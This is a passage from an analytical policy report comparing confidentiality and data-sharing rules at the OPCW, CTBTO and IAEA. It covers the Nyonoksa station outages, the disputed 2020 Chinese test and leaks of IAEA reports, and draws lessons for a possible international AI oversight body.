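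In practice, members receive less than the annex might suggest. The secretariat distributes the declarations twice a year in redacted form, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025). The policy does not list what the secretariat may remove from a declaration. Redaction may be a reasonable way to protect companies, but it gives the secretariat some discretion over information that members have an unconditional right to receive. An AI body that copied this arrangement should state in its rules which fields of a declaration all members get.

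Members have an equal right to the declarations, but some can collect them more conveniently than others. The system described in the update sends encrypted files, up to the Highly Protected class, to as many as four named people in each government. By 30 April 2025, 67 members had registered, with 124 active users between them. Only 4% of those users, or about five people, were from Africa. Members that have not registered still rely on older methods such as personal collection and the diplomatic pouch.

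### One plant's declaration and inspection

Suppose a plant makes thiodiglycol, a chemical that manufacturers use in inks and dyes but that a weapons programme could turn into mustard gas. Because of that risk, the company reports its production to its government. The National Authority, the office through which each member deals with the OPCW, then prepares a declaration giving the plant's location and the amount of thiodiglycol it produced in the past year. The government chooses the declaration's confidentiality class, so a company that wants stronger protection has to persuade its own officials. In this example, they mark the declaration Protected.

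A government can encrypt its declaration and upload it through the electronic system. By the end of April 2025, the secretariat had received 77 declarations on activities in 2024, 40 of them this way. The OPCW's 2008 handbook supplement gives delivery by hand as the alternative. An accredited representative makes an appointment, takes the document to a particular room at headquarters in The Hague and gets a signed receipt, with two staff members present. In the supplement, the OPCW asks governments not to send classified documents by ordinary email, post, courier or fax.

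The secretariat stores the declaration under a code. Staff who check that country's declarations can open it, and the country has had 30 days' notice of their clearance. Other members receive the redacted version in the next batch, and one of them may be the home country of the company's main competitor. Officials there are allowed to use the declaration to judge whether the producing country is complying with the convention, but passing it to the competitor would be a breach.

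Inspectors later visit the plant to check the government's declaration. They may need to see process diagrams, site plans or a list of customers with the amounts each one bought, and they must treat such material as Highly Protected during the visit. In most inspections it can stay at the plant, in which case it never enters the secretariat's files and no other member receives it.

The inspectors may also notice something unrelated to the convention, such as an unusual catalyst in the next production line. They are not allowed to record it or discuss it further, even within the team. The OPCW policy defines information so broadly that it includes dust on a filter and chemicals carried on clothing, since a laboratory could analyse either. It therefore allows extra cleaning of equipment and a change of clothes, and lets the state keep parts that carry unrelated secrets. If nothing else works,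 the equipment may have to stay behind.

Before the inspectors leave, the state receives copies of the material they have gathered. They may not take information off the site without the state's consent if the state regards it as confidential and has no copy of it. But if the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that a fact is relevant to compliance, they include it in their preliminary findings despite the state's objection.

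Samples are normally Highly Protected. An outside laboratory may analyse them only under a secrecy agreement, and must then destroy them or return them to the secretariat. The inspection report is normally Protected and goes to the secretariat and the inspected state. The annex does not require the secretariat to send individual inspection reports routinely to all members. If necessary, the secretariat must put the information into a less sensitive form before passing it to anyone else. Members otherwise learn about the results of inspections from general reports, including a yearly one on verification.

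The competitor's government would thus probably know that the plant exists and roughly what it makes, but would not have the process diagrams. An AI body could similarly circulate declarations of computing power and leave the details of dangerous tests with the developer. Protecting those details would be harder than at a chemical plant, because a short prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is much easier for an inspector to memorise than the plans of a production line.

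### Investigation, discipline and liability

Under the policy, any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information is a breach of confidentiality, even if it was unintended and caused no harm. Staff can also violate their duties without disclosing anything, for example by taking a file home and creating a clear risk that someone else will read it.

The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is sufficient indication of a violation, and must always do so if a member alleges a breach. The investigation starts with a preliminary review. If this finds too little evidence to support the allegation, the Director-General may close the case. If it finds enough, and the breach affects a member's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. An employee under suspicion may lose access to information, have their pay stopped or, in a serious case,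 be suspended while the investigation continues.

An investigation that lasts more than three months normally requires a progress report. People directly involved and the state that complained receive the full final report, and any other member can ask for a version without the confidential details. The Director-General must also summarise the final report in a yearly report to all members, which covers losses of information as well as breaches and alleged breaches. The IAEA's annual safeguards report gives no figures on these incidents, so on paper OPCW members have a better chance of learning how often the rules fail.

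Serving staff who break the rules face discipline under the staff regulations. For former staff, the policy lists three possible measures: written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. These are more specific than the IAEA's measures but may not deter someone who has already retired and withdrawn the money. The OPCW faced this problem in practice when documents about the attack in Douma, Syria, leaked.

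OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official work, and former staff may keep it for what they did while employed. The Director-General may waive this immunity only for a serious breach that has caused damage and for which a particular person was responsible. Prosecution also requires a national court with jurisdiction, and the policy leaves members to make sure their laws provide for this. If the suspect lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can only seek permission to consult that country and encourage it to act.

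The procedure is weakest when a government is responsible for the breach, which is a real possibility given that foreign agents tried to hack the OPCW in 2018. A member state that appears to have caused a breach must help the Director-General to resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General may ask the Executive Council to do more. But the policy sets no penalty for the state, and the Council includes governments with political reasons to protect or accuse it.

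Under the OPCW's annex, the organisation is also not liable for any breach of confidentiality by members of its secretariat. If a careless inspector leaked a company's valuable process, the company would have to seek compensation from the inspector, its own government or whoever used the secret. The policy does not create a right to compensation from any of them. The terms of use for the electronic system provide that both users and the secretariat "may be held liable" for unauthorised disclosure, but these terms could hardly override the treaty.

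One argument for this rule is that the members fund the OPCW, and one large claim could take money away from inspections. An AI body would find the rule harder to justify, because the trade secrets it handled could be worth far more than those of an ordinary chemical plant, and companies would ask who bore the risk. A compulsory insurance fund might meet part of this objection, but the OPCW has no such fund to learn from.

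### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's investigation can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, a standing body that considers breaches involving both a member and the organisation. The Commission can also hear disputes that the conference of all members refers to it or that two members agree to bring.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. Governments nominate them for their experience in fields such as law, the chemical industry, data security or military security, and the conference appoints them. They may not hold any other office in the organisation. The members appointed for May 2025 to April 2027 include nationals of China, Iran, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting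 of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

Only the Director-General or a member state can start proceedings over a breach involving the organisation, so a company must again rely on its government. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) require the party bringing the case to describe the alleged violation, the circumstances and any damage. The Commission meets in private and seeks consensus, but it can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. To keep the information from spreading further during the dispute, Secretariat staff who assist the Commission need special clearance for the case, and the parties are told their names at least ten days beforehand where possible.

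The Commission first tries to settle the dispute by agreement. Its chair must offer mediation within 21 days after the other side's defence is served. If mediation fails, the Commission can move to fact-finding or conciliation, and must issue a final report within 30 days of the hearing. The report covers whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what the remedy should be.

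These reports are not binding. The Commission can make a binding decision only when both parties are states and have agreed to arbitration. It could therefore investigate, find that the secretariat had leaked a company's secrets, and recommend a remedy, but it could not order the OPCW to pay.

The procedures last changed when the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) updated cross-references to match the policy's new numbering. The Commission's powers, membership and deadlines stayed the same.

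Recent annual meetings have been mainly about preparation. In May 2024 the members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented dispute, helped for the first time by representatives of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers international disputes from The Hague. Melono noted that the court has been the Commission's registry under an agreement signed in 1998, which lets the Commission receive cases without going through the secretariat, which it may have to judge. The next meeting opened on 29 October 2025 with the newly appointed members, and the announcement mentioned no change to their powers or procedures.

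As far as the public record shows, the Commission has never decided a real case. The OPCW (2016) reported in May 2016 that nobody had asked the Commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. No later official count appears to be public, but the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists only decisions on the Commission's rules, early meeting reports and a resignation.

This does not mean that the OPCW has had no breaches. The Director-General investigates first and may settle a complaint before it goes further. A government might also hesitate to start a case because it could win and still receive no money. Above all, a state that wants to prove its secret leaked has to explain the secret, and why it matters, to a panel that may include nationals of its rivals.

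## How CTBTO monitoring data are shared and how that has worked

The CTBTO shares more than either of the other two bodies. It gives every signatory the raw readings from its monitoring stations as well as its own analysis of them, whereas the OPCW sends its members redacted declarations. A government that distrusts the CTBTO's secretariat can therefore repeat the analysis itself. The system has run for more than two decades, even though the treaty is not in force. Events in 2011, 2019 and 2026 exposed some of its weaknesses.

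### From the station to the national analyst

The IMS uses four methods. Seismic stations record tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for radioactive gases. The first three methods help locate an explosion, but only radioactive traces can prove it was nuclear.

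Most stations send their readings to Vienna continuously, while auxiliary seismic stations send theirs on request. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page, each transmission carries a time stamp and a digital signature so the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. For the CTBTO, this check is at least as important as secrecy, because a state that could alter its readings undetected could hide a test.

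The International Data Centre, part of the secretariat, then searches the readings for events. Its computers look for signals at each station and work out which signals from different stations have the same source. Analysts review the results. Signatories receive several products during this process.

| Product | Usual timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic event list | 1 hour after the event | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
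| Second automatic event list | 4 hours after the event | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound stations |
| Third automatic event list | 6 hours after the event | Readings that arrived later |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within 2 days of the event | Corrections by analysts |
| Automatic Radionuclide Report | At least 2 days after radioactive material reaches a station | Computer analysis of the air sample |
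| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after sample collection | Review by experts |

Radioactive material can take days or weeks to reach a station, so evidence that an explosion was nuclear may arrive long after the seismic bulletin. Analysts use weather data to trace the material back to the area it could have come from.

The raw data are continuous recordings and radiation measurements, whereas a bulletin lists only the events that the centre has identified, with their time, place, depth and size. A faint tremor may therefore appear in the recordings but in no bulletin. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) examined the bulletins for a region that includes Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and they appeared to be complete only down to about magnitude 4. In earlier trials, researchers used a more sensitive method, comparing new signals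 with the stored waveforms of past events nearby, and found 50% to 70% more events that met the centre's own criteria.

A government accesses both kinds of material through a secure signatory account. Its diplomatic mission or official contact point nominates the people who may log in, according to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* page. A National Data Centre, often an existing earthquake institute or radiation-monitoring agency, usually does the analysis, though some states divide the work among several institutions.

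The treaty's Protocol leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test to states rather than the secretariat, and has no provision for the secretariat to calculate an explosion's yield (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). The IAEA's secretariat, by contrast, draws conclusions about each state under safeguards. The CTBTO's arrangement spares international staff from having to accuse a member, and it gives governments a strong reason to insist on the raw data, since they could hardly make the judgement without it. The disadvantage is that 187 governments can reach different conclusions from the same recording.

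### The rules on access

Article II of the treaty, reprinted in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), has two paragraphs on confidentiality. Paragraph 6 requires the organisation to work in the least intrusive way that still achieves its aims and to request only the information it needs. The organisation must also take "every precaution", a phrase also used in the IAEA's model agreement, to protect confidential information about civil and military activities.

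Paragraph 7 requires states to treat as confidential whatever they receive "in confidence" from the organisation, and to use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the treaty. Unlike the OPCW's policy, the two paragraphs contain no instructions on handling documents. They also set no penalty. Once the treaty is in force, the conference of members could suspend the rights of a state that broke it, but could not expel that state, because the treaty guarantees that no party can lose its membership.

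In November 1998 the Preparatory Commission adopted its own decision on access to data for the period before the treaty's entry into force, *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). The CTBTO's account of that session stated that data and products would go to signatories for final analysis. The CTBTO also promised all signatories "equal and timely access to all data" in *CTBT offers signatory states additional benefits*.

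Any state that has signed the treaty is entitled to full access, even if it has not ratified, as is the case for the United States and China. Non-signatories have no such right. This gives governments a reason to sign, but they can put off the harder decision to ratify without losing access.

The Commission later wrote separate rules for outside contractors. The CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* limit an organisation working for the secretariat to the data its task requires, and end its access when the contract ends. No more than three people per contract may request data, and they may not pass it to anyone else. The secretariat monitors automatic downloads to check that they include only data the contract allows.

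Contractors do not receive screened bulletins, from which the centre has filtered out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear. The procedures give no reason, but a likely one is that a screened bulletin comes close to the judgement reserved for states and could start a political dispute if a contractor published it. Contractors must also send the secretariat an advance copy of any publication, and may publish if the secretariat does not object within five working days.

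The virtual Data Exploitation Centre applies much the same policy to other researchers. Access is free, but as a rule only organisations can apply, and the secretariat must accept the project's scientific purpose. Those who request data must state their nationality. According to the CTBTO's *vDec* page, everyone taking part in the research and the person legally responsible for the organisation sign a confidentiality contract. The contract limits the data to a particular area and period. Researchers may publish their findings but not the raw readings.

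Few researchers use this route. In December 2025 the centre had 28 active contracts covering 60 users in 13 countries, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Their results are also harder to check, because they may not publish the raw readings and another scientist who wants to repeat the analysis must first obtain a contract.

Tsunami-warning centres receive CTBTO data under separate agreements, because warnings can't wait for a research contract. The centres can use the data to judge whether an undersea earthquake is likely to send a dangerous wave towards the coast. In 2025, Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign such agreements. An AI body could make similar arrangements for incident reports, with a faster channel for people who have to act on a warning than for those who want to study it.

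On-site inspections would follow much stricter rules, because inspectors would enter a state's territory and might come close to military sites. Once the treaty is in force, any member could request an inspection, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve it. Under the treaty's Protocol, the inspected state could cover sensitive equipment and restrict radiation measurements to determining whether the relevant kinds of radiation were present. It could also declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each, covering no more than 50 square kilometres in total.

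The inspected state would then have 48 hours to comment on the draft report and to identify information it thought irrelevant to the inspection and wanted kept within the secretariat. The final report would be shared with all members, as monitoring data are now, but only after the state had had a chance to limit what inspectors saw and to object to their draft.

For now, the secretariat is training prospective inspectors from 74 states. It planned a full-scale field exercise in Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014.

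### Why governments accept such wide sharing

CTBTO data are easier to share than a factory's records, mainly because the sensors detect things that cross borders, such as tremors and radioactive gases. A state can't keep these to itself by denying access to a site. A seismometer in Kazakhstan picks up events in China without China's permission, and its recordings do not show how a weapon works.

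Governments and research institutes also have their own monitoring stations. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) notes that international and national networks can detect much smaller explosions around some former test sites than the CTBTO's general threshold suggests. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, describes the CTBTO's sensors as often less capable than national systems. The CTBTO's data therefore add little to what a large power with a good network could find out itself, but smaller countries gain far more from them.

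CTBTO data can still be sensitive. The timing of most of Kitov's candidate events around western China suggested open-pit mining and other industry, and radionuclide stations can pick up traces of an accident that a government would rather not discuss. These disclosures are side effects of looking for nuclear tests, and they are usually much less damaging than the loss of a design or a production process. This openness is tolerable mainly because the data are collected from outside sensitive sites. A similar monitoring network for AI would lack that feature, since most findings would come from inside a developer's own computers.

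### Equal access and unequal ability

A government needs seismologists, software and a reliable connection to make much use of its right to raw data. According to the CTBTO's description of its data centre, more than 100 National Data Centres and tsunami-warning centres are connected to its communications network. The treaty has 187 signatories. This suggests that many signatories are poorly equipped to do their own analysis, though the comparison is only a rough guide because some governments may log in over the ordinary internet instead.

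The secretariat launched the National Data Centres for All programme in 2022 to reduce the gap. By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated secure accounts, 17 had set up or re-established a data centre, and 19 had received computer equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres in 2025, and the secretariat installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen. The equipment is intended for the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, according to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*.

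These figures measure what the secretariat has delivered, not how well governments use it. They also show slow progress, as some signatories still had no working account more than 20 years after the Commission's 1998 decision. Centres can also lapse when trained staff leave or equipment breaks, as the word "reactivated" suggests. The secretariat has begun interviewing staff at new centres and examining how they use the data, which should give a better measure of success.

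The CTBTO also distributes a free software package, "NDC in a box", that lets a national centre process recordings much as the secretariat does in Vienna. In 2025 the CTBTO held 24 training events for data-centre staff and related specialists, with over 500 participants. But a state with two trained analysts still can't examine a doubtful signal as closely as one with a national laboratory. It will probably rely on the secretariat's bulletin or on an ally's opinion. An AI body would face a larger version of this problem, because few governments could evaluate an advanced model even if they received all the data.

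### Fukushima, 2011

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami severely damaged the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and CTBTO stations detected the radioactive material that escaped. Nobody suspected a nuclear test, but people in many countries wanted to know how much radiation would reach them. The CTBTO shared its readings with signatories and also with the IAEA and the World Health Organization. It did not publish the raw data, so independent scientists had to rely on what governments and institutes chose to release.

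There was little reason to withhold the readings, because they revealed no weapon design or trade secret and the accident was already public knowledge. A better argument for caution was that raw radiation figures can alarm people who can't interpret them, but the organisation could have published an explanation with the data. The obstacle was the access rules, which were written for a treaty on nuclear tests and made no general exception for other kinds of emergency. An AI body should decide in advance who can release a finding when the public is in danger, and how quickly.

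### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotope power sources", according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). Three of the CTBTO's seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded the blast. The organisation's radionuclide stations in Russia might have shown what had been burning or leaking, but several stopped sending data.

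Dubna and Kirov, the two stations closest to the site, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that this was just before any radioactive particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation posted by Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary. The Fiji Times reported that Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped transmitting on 13 August. The simulated plume reached Zalesovo that day, but the simulation did not cover Bilibino, which is in far eastern Siberia. DW listed a fifth station, Peledui, and reported that it and Bilibino had since come back online.

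Russian officials blamed communication problems. That was possible, because the CTBTO's stations do fail for ordinary reasons, such as power cuts and rodents chewing through cables. In 2025 the CTBTO's communications network was available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. If each of the seven Russian radionuclide stations then in operation had independently been out of contact 3.4% of the time, the chance of at least four being out of contact at a given moment would have been about 1 in 23,000.

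That calculation is only a rough guide, since stations in one country may share an operator or a network, so a single fault could take several offline. But the timing also makes coincidence less likely. Michael Schöppner, a Vienna-based scientist who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the pattern could mean someone had switched the stations off deliberately. A 2019 guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, raised the same suspicion. The evidence doesn't prove deliberate interference, but that seems the more likely explanation.

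If Russia did interfere, it gained little. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute in California, told Dawn that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. Other sources also provided some of the missing information. By 26 August, a running log at the University of Vienna (2019) included reports of fission isotopes, which pointed to a reactor accident rather than a simple isotope source.

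Zerbo responded partly by making the outages public. On 18 August he announced that the secretariat was dealing with technical problems at two neighbouring stations and that all data were available to member states. That was true only of the data that had arrived, and the right to equal access did not help states get the rest. The secretariat had few other ways to put pressure on Russia. The treaty was not in force, and even at the end of 2025 only 42 of the 89 states that host monitoring facilities had a formal agreement or arrangement in force with the Commission.

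China has also faced such complaints. The US State Department noted in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish research institute PISM. Transmissions from both Russia and China eventually resumed. The case suggests that an AI body should publish a record of missing reports, since an unexplained gap can be informative even when the missing data would have been secret.

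### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had tried to hide its testing by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests.

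The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied the same day. He said in a statement from the CTBTO (2026) that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed that finding. On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said in a second statement from the CTBTO (2026) that the IMS had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart at 9:18. The system can identify explosions consistent with a nuclear test if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so their cause could not be established from these data alone.

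Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the two events only in its second statement, and suggests that American officials may have been in contact with the secretariat. A simpler explanation could be that the first statement was based on the reviewed bulletin and the second on raw data. Kitov found only one event in the bulletin for the area that day, a larger one more than an hour after 9:18. The signals at 9:18 came from a single station, PS23 in Kazakhstan, while the centre normally builds its bulletins by matching signals from several stations. The bulletin therefore showed nothing at 9:18, but someone who knew the exact time could find a signal in the recordings. The two statements would then be compatible, although the first was easy to mistake for a denial that anything had happened.

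Kitov also ran an automatic search of the recordings for 21 to 23 June, using the more sensitive method. The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts would still have to confirm the candidates, and Kitov did not identify any as the alleged test.

NORSAR, the seismological institute that serves as Norway's National Data Centre, made its own assessment within two days of Yeaw's speech. Liang reports that NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region with some features of an explosion. But small earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

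SWP considers a test more likely, though it accepts that the evidence is inconclusive. It cites an American estimate that the signal matched an explosion of 10 tonnes. Decoupling in rock could have reduced the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, which would mean a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. But the result depends heavily on the assumed cavity. Kitov cites a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities, which would give only 50 to 100 tonnes. All these yields assume that the signal came from an explosion rather than an earthquake.

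SWP also argues that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. This fits the 12-second delay, but the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and a cavity would collapse where the explosion had been. A single station can give only rough locations, so the discrepancy does not disprove the theory, but SWP's confidence that the event took place beneath the test site is hard to justify from the public data.

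Wide sharing worked fairly well in this dispute but did not settle it. The United States made its case partly with data from an international station, and outsiders could check that part but not any secret evidence. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to tell the American broadcaster NPR whether the government had more than the seismic readings. Some governments may therefore have had evidence that others lacked, even though they had equal access to the CTBTO's data.

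The United States has since tried to improve its ability to detect such explosions. On 30 September 2026 its National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Better detection could help with future cases, but the most direct way to resolve this one would have been to question China formally and, if necessary, send inspectors to look for radioactive traces. The treaty provides for both, but only after the United States and China, among others, have ratified it.

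## The IAEA's record: intelligence received and reports leaked

The evidence on how well the IAEA keeps secrets seems to conflict, but differences in who receives each kind of information explain much of the conflict. Research on nuclear intelligence suggests that governments told the agency more once it could protect the information. Yet Iran has complained since 2005 that confidential reports about its nuclear programme reach the press, and news agencies do quote them, sometimes within hours after they circulate.

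### Why governments hand over intelligence

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked what states had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency began to accept members' intelligence about one another, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. This gave it leads it could not have found itself, but governments had to share information they normally guard closely.

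In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) examined when governments are willing to do this. A government faces a disclosure dilemma if it would gain by revealing another state's violation but would also lose by it, because the revelation could expose how it found out. In their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they call the gain an "incrimination benefit" and the loss an "adaptation cost". There is no dilemma if the government would gain nothing, because it stays silent, or if it would lose nothing, because it can publish.

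Disclosing intelligence can do severe harm if the target adapts to it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that revealed mass graves, and Serb forces went back and destroyed the evidence. Fear of such harm can also keep a government quiet. In 1978, according to an earlier draft of Carnegie and Carson's book, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against Pakistan, but kept the information to themselves.

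A government could try to avoid the dilemma by removing the sensitive details and publishing only its conclusion. Other governments would then have little reason to believe the conclusion, since the government publishing it usually has an interest in the case. Or it could show the details only to close allies, but they may be too few to decide the matter. The draft gives the example of an American government that would trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected weapons programme, but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

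An international organisation can help if it has secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical work. It receives the details, checks them, and tells its members its conclusions without showing the source. Its storage does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Members still used the systems, which kept the information from most other governments.

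In their 2019 study, Carnegie and Carson tested this account on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. In the wider project, they compared how organisations performed before and after reforms that introduced or removed a confidentiality system. For the IAEA, the important reforms followed the discovery in Iraq. Carnegie and Carson concluded that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led governments to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

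The finding about sharing is easier to accept than the finding about facilities, because a government deciding whether to brief the agency will ask who else will see the material. The number of suspected facilities depends on much more, including each country's security fears and the pressure on it to stop. Since these are only suspected facilities, the number could also fall if countries built fewer secret plants or if they hid them better.

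Timing is a problem for both findings. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) treats 1991 as the start of a new phase in efforts against proliferation, because the Gulf War led to major reforms and the end of the Cold War left the United States as the only superpower. Any of these changes could have increased intelligence sharing or discouraged secret programmes, even if the agency had not improved how it stored its documents. A comparison over time cannot easily separate their effects, especially because so few countries have sought nuclear weapons.

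The records are also uneven. According to Carnegie and Carson's replication data, they come from the IAEA and from collections such as the CIA's public reading room and the Wilson Center's digital archive. These hold a lot of American material, so the data probably miss disclosures by other governments and recent ones that remain classified. The study also concerns what governments tell the agency about other countries, so it can't show whether the agency protects what a country reveals about itself, which is what Iran complains about.

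Better protection for intelligence also gives influence to the states that have the most of it. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more with the IAEA than any other member, and this has drawn the agency's attention towards non-allies such as Iran and away from American allies such as Pakistan. The United States can have this effect just by choosing which true information to pass on.

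The secrecy that persuades some governments to cooperate can also make an accused country trust the agency less, because that country may struggle to answer evidence it cannot see. In 2008 the agency questioned Iran about documents on alleged weapons work but could not give it copies of some of them, because the agency had only been shown the originals. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a later assessment of the Iranian case by two former IAEA employees, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who called the lack of a transparent process a "structural weakness".

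A universal AI body would face the same choice if a government offered it intelligence about a foreign laboratory. It could promise to protect the source, but it would then need a way for the laboratory to respond, such as a written summary of the allegation or an independent expert who could read the original intelligence.

### When publicity weakens the rules

Carnegie and Carson argue in a 2018 article that exposing a violation can weaken the rule that was broken, although governments often assume the opposite. If states learn that many others are breaking a rule, they may expect less disgrace for breaking it themselves. News of a violation may also frighten a neighbour into responding in kind, as when one country's bomb programme persuades a rival to start its own.

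The article sets out the argument as a game between three states. The first may break a rule, and the second, a well-informed enforcer, sees whether it does. The enforcer can publish what it knows or hide it, and the third state then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer hides a violation only when publishing would not make the violator stop and the enforcer expects it to lead the third state to break the rule.

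Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with declassified American records. In 1975 the United States discovered that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon. It expected pressure to succeed because South Korea depended on it for trade, aid and defence. American officials quietly warned countries that might supply the technology and arranged for the story to reach newspapers. South Korea suspended its programme the following year. By contrast, the United States withheld information about India and about Iraq's programme in the 1980s. It did publicise the programmes of Argentina and Brazil, although it doubted that it could reverse them.

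These records, which include a 1975 CIA analysis that recommended delaying and obscuring new nuclear debuts, are good evidence of what American officials believed. They are weaker evidence that publicity would have caused more proliferation, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the officials had chosen differently. According to the article, secrecy is also dangerous because states that know an enforcer sometimes hides violations may suspect hidden programmes everywhere and arm against countries that have none.

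An international organisation has less freedom than a single government to hide what it finds. This may reassure members that they are not missing violations, but it also means some alarming findings will come out. News of one country's breakthrough in a dangerous AI capability could encourage rivals to hurry, particularly if nobody could make the first country stop. A leak is worse in this respect than a planned announcement, because it gives governments no time to agree on a response.

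In the South Korean case, the United States deliberately gave the story to the press, and in public it looked much like an ordinary leak. A confidential report that appears in a newspaper may have come from a careless official or from a government that wants to put pressure on the country concerned.

### UNSCOM and the flow of information outwards

The UN inspections in Iraq show what can happen when intelligence agencies get too close to an inspection body. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and the United States flew reconnaissance aircraft for it.

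Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing American and UN officials, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces. Some of the eavesdropping served the inspections, because the units that guarded Saddam Hussein were also suspected of hiding weapons. But the same intercepts could help a foreign military find targets. The newspapers also reported that American intelligence had collected some of the material without UNSCOM's knowledge.

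By then the inspectors had already withdrawn. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British forces bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. The withdrawal followed a long dispute over access and was not caused by the spying reports, but those reports made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, a former Director General of the IAEA, insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors.

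Carnegie and Carson describe an organisation that receives secrets and keeps them. This case does not refute their argument, because UNSCOM received plenty of intelligence but its staff and equipment also gave governments a way to collect more. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both inspectors and intelligence agencies but considers it critical to verification. The risk to inspectors depends partly on who employs them. An AI body might borrow its specialists from governments or leading laboratories, because few others could do the work, and it would then have a problem similar to UNSCOM's.

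### Iran's complaints from 2005 to 2020

Iran was complaining about leaks by 2005, three years after opposition groups revealed undeclared sites and set off the international dispute over its nuclear programme. On 12 September that year, it wrote to the IAEA that Western media had always released the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met to discuss them. It also asked the agency to consider Iran's national security, given the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran quoted this letter in its complaint of February 2021, which the IAEA circulated to members.

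Twelve days after the 2005 letter, the Board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Iran therefore had a motive to discredit the reports the Board was about to rely on. But the complaint was partly correct, because journalists had been quoting restricted reports.

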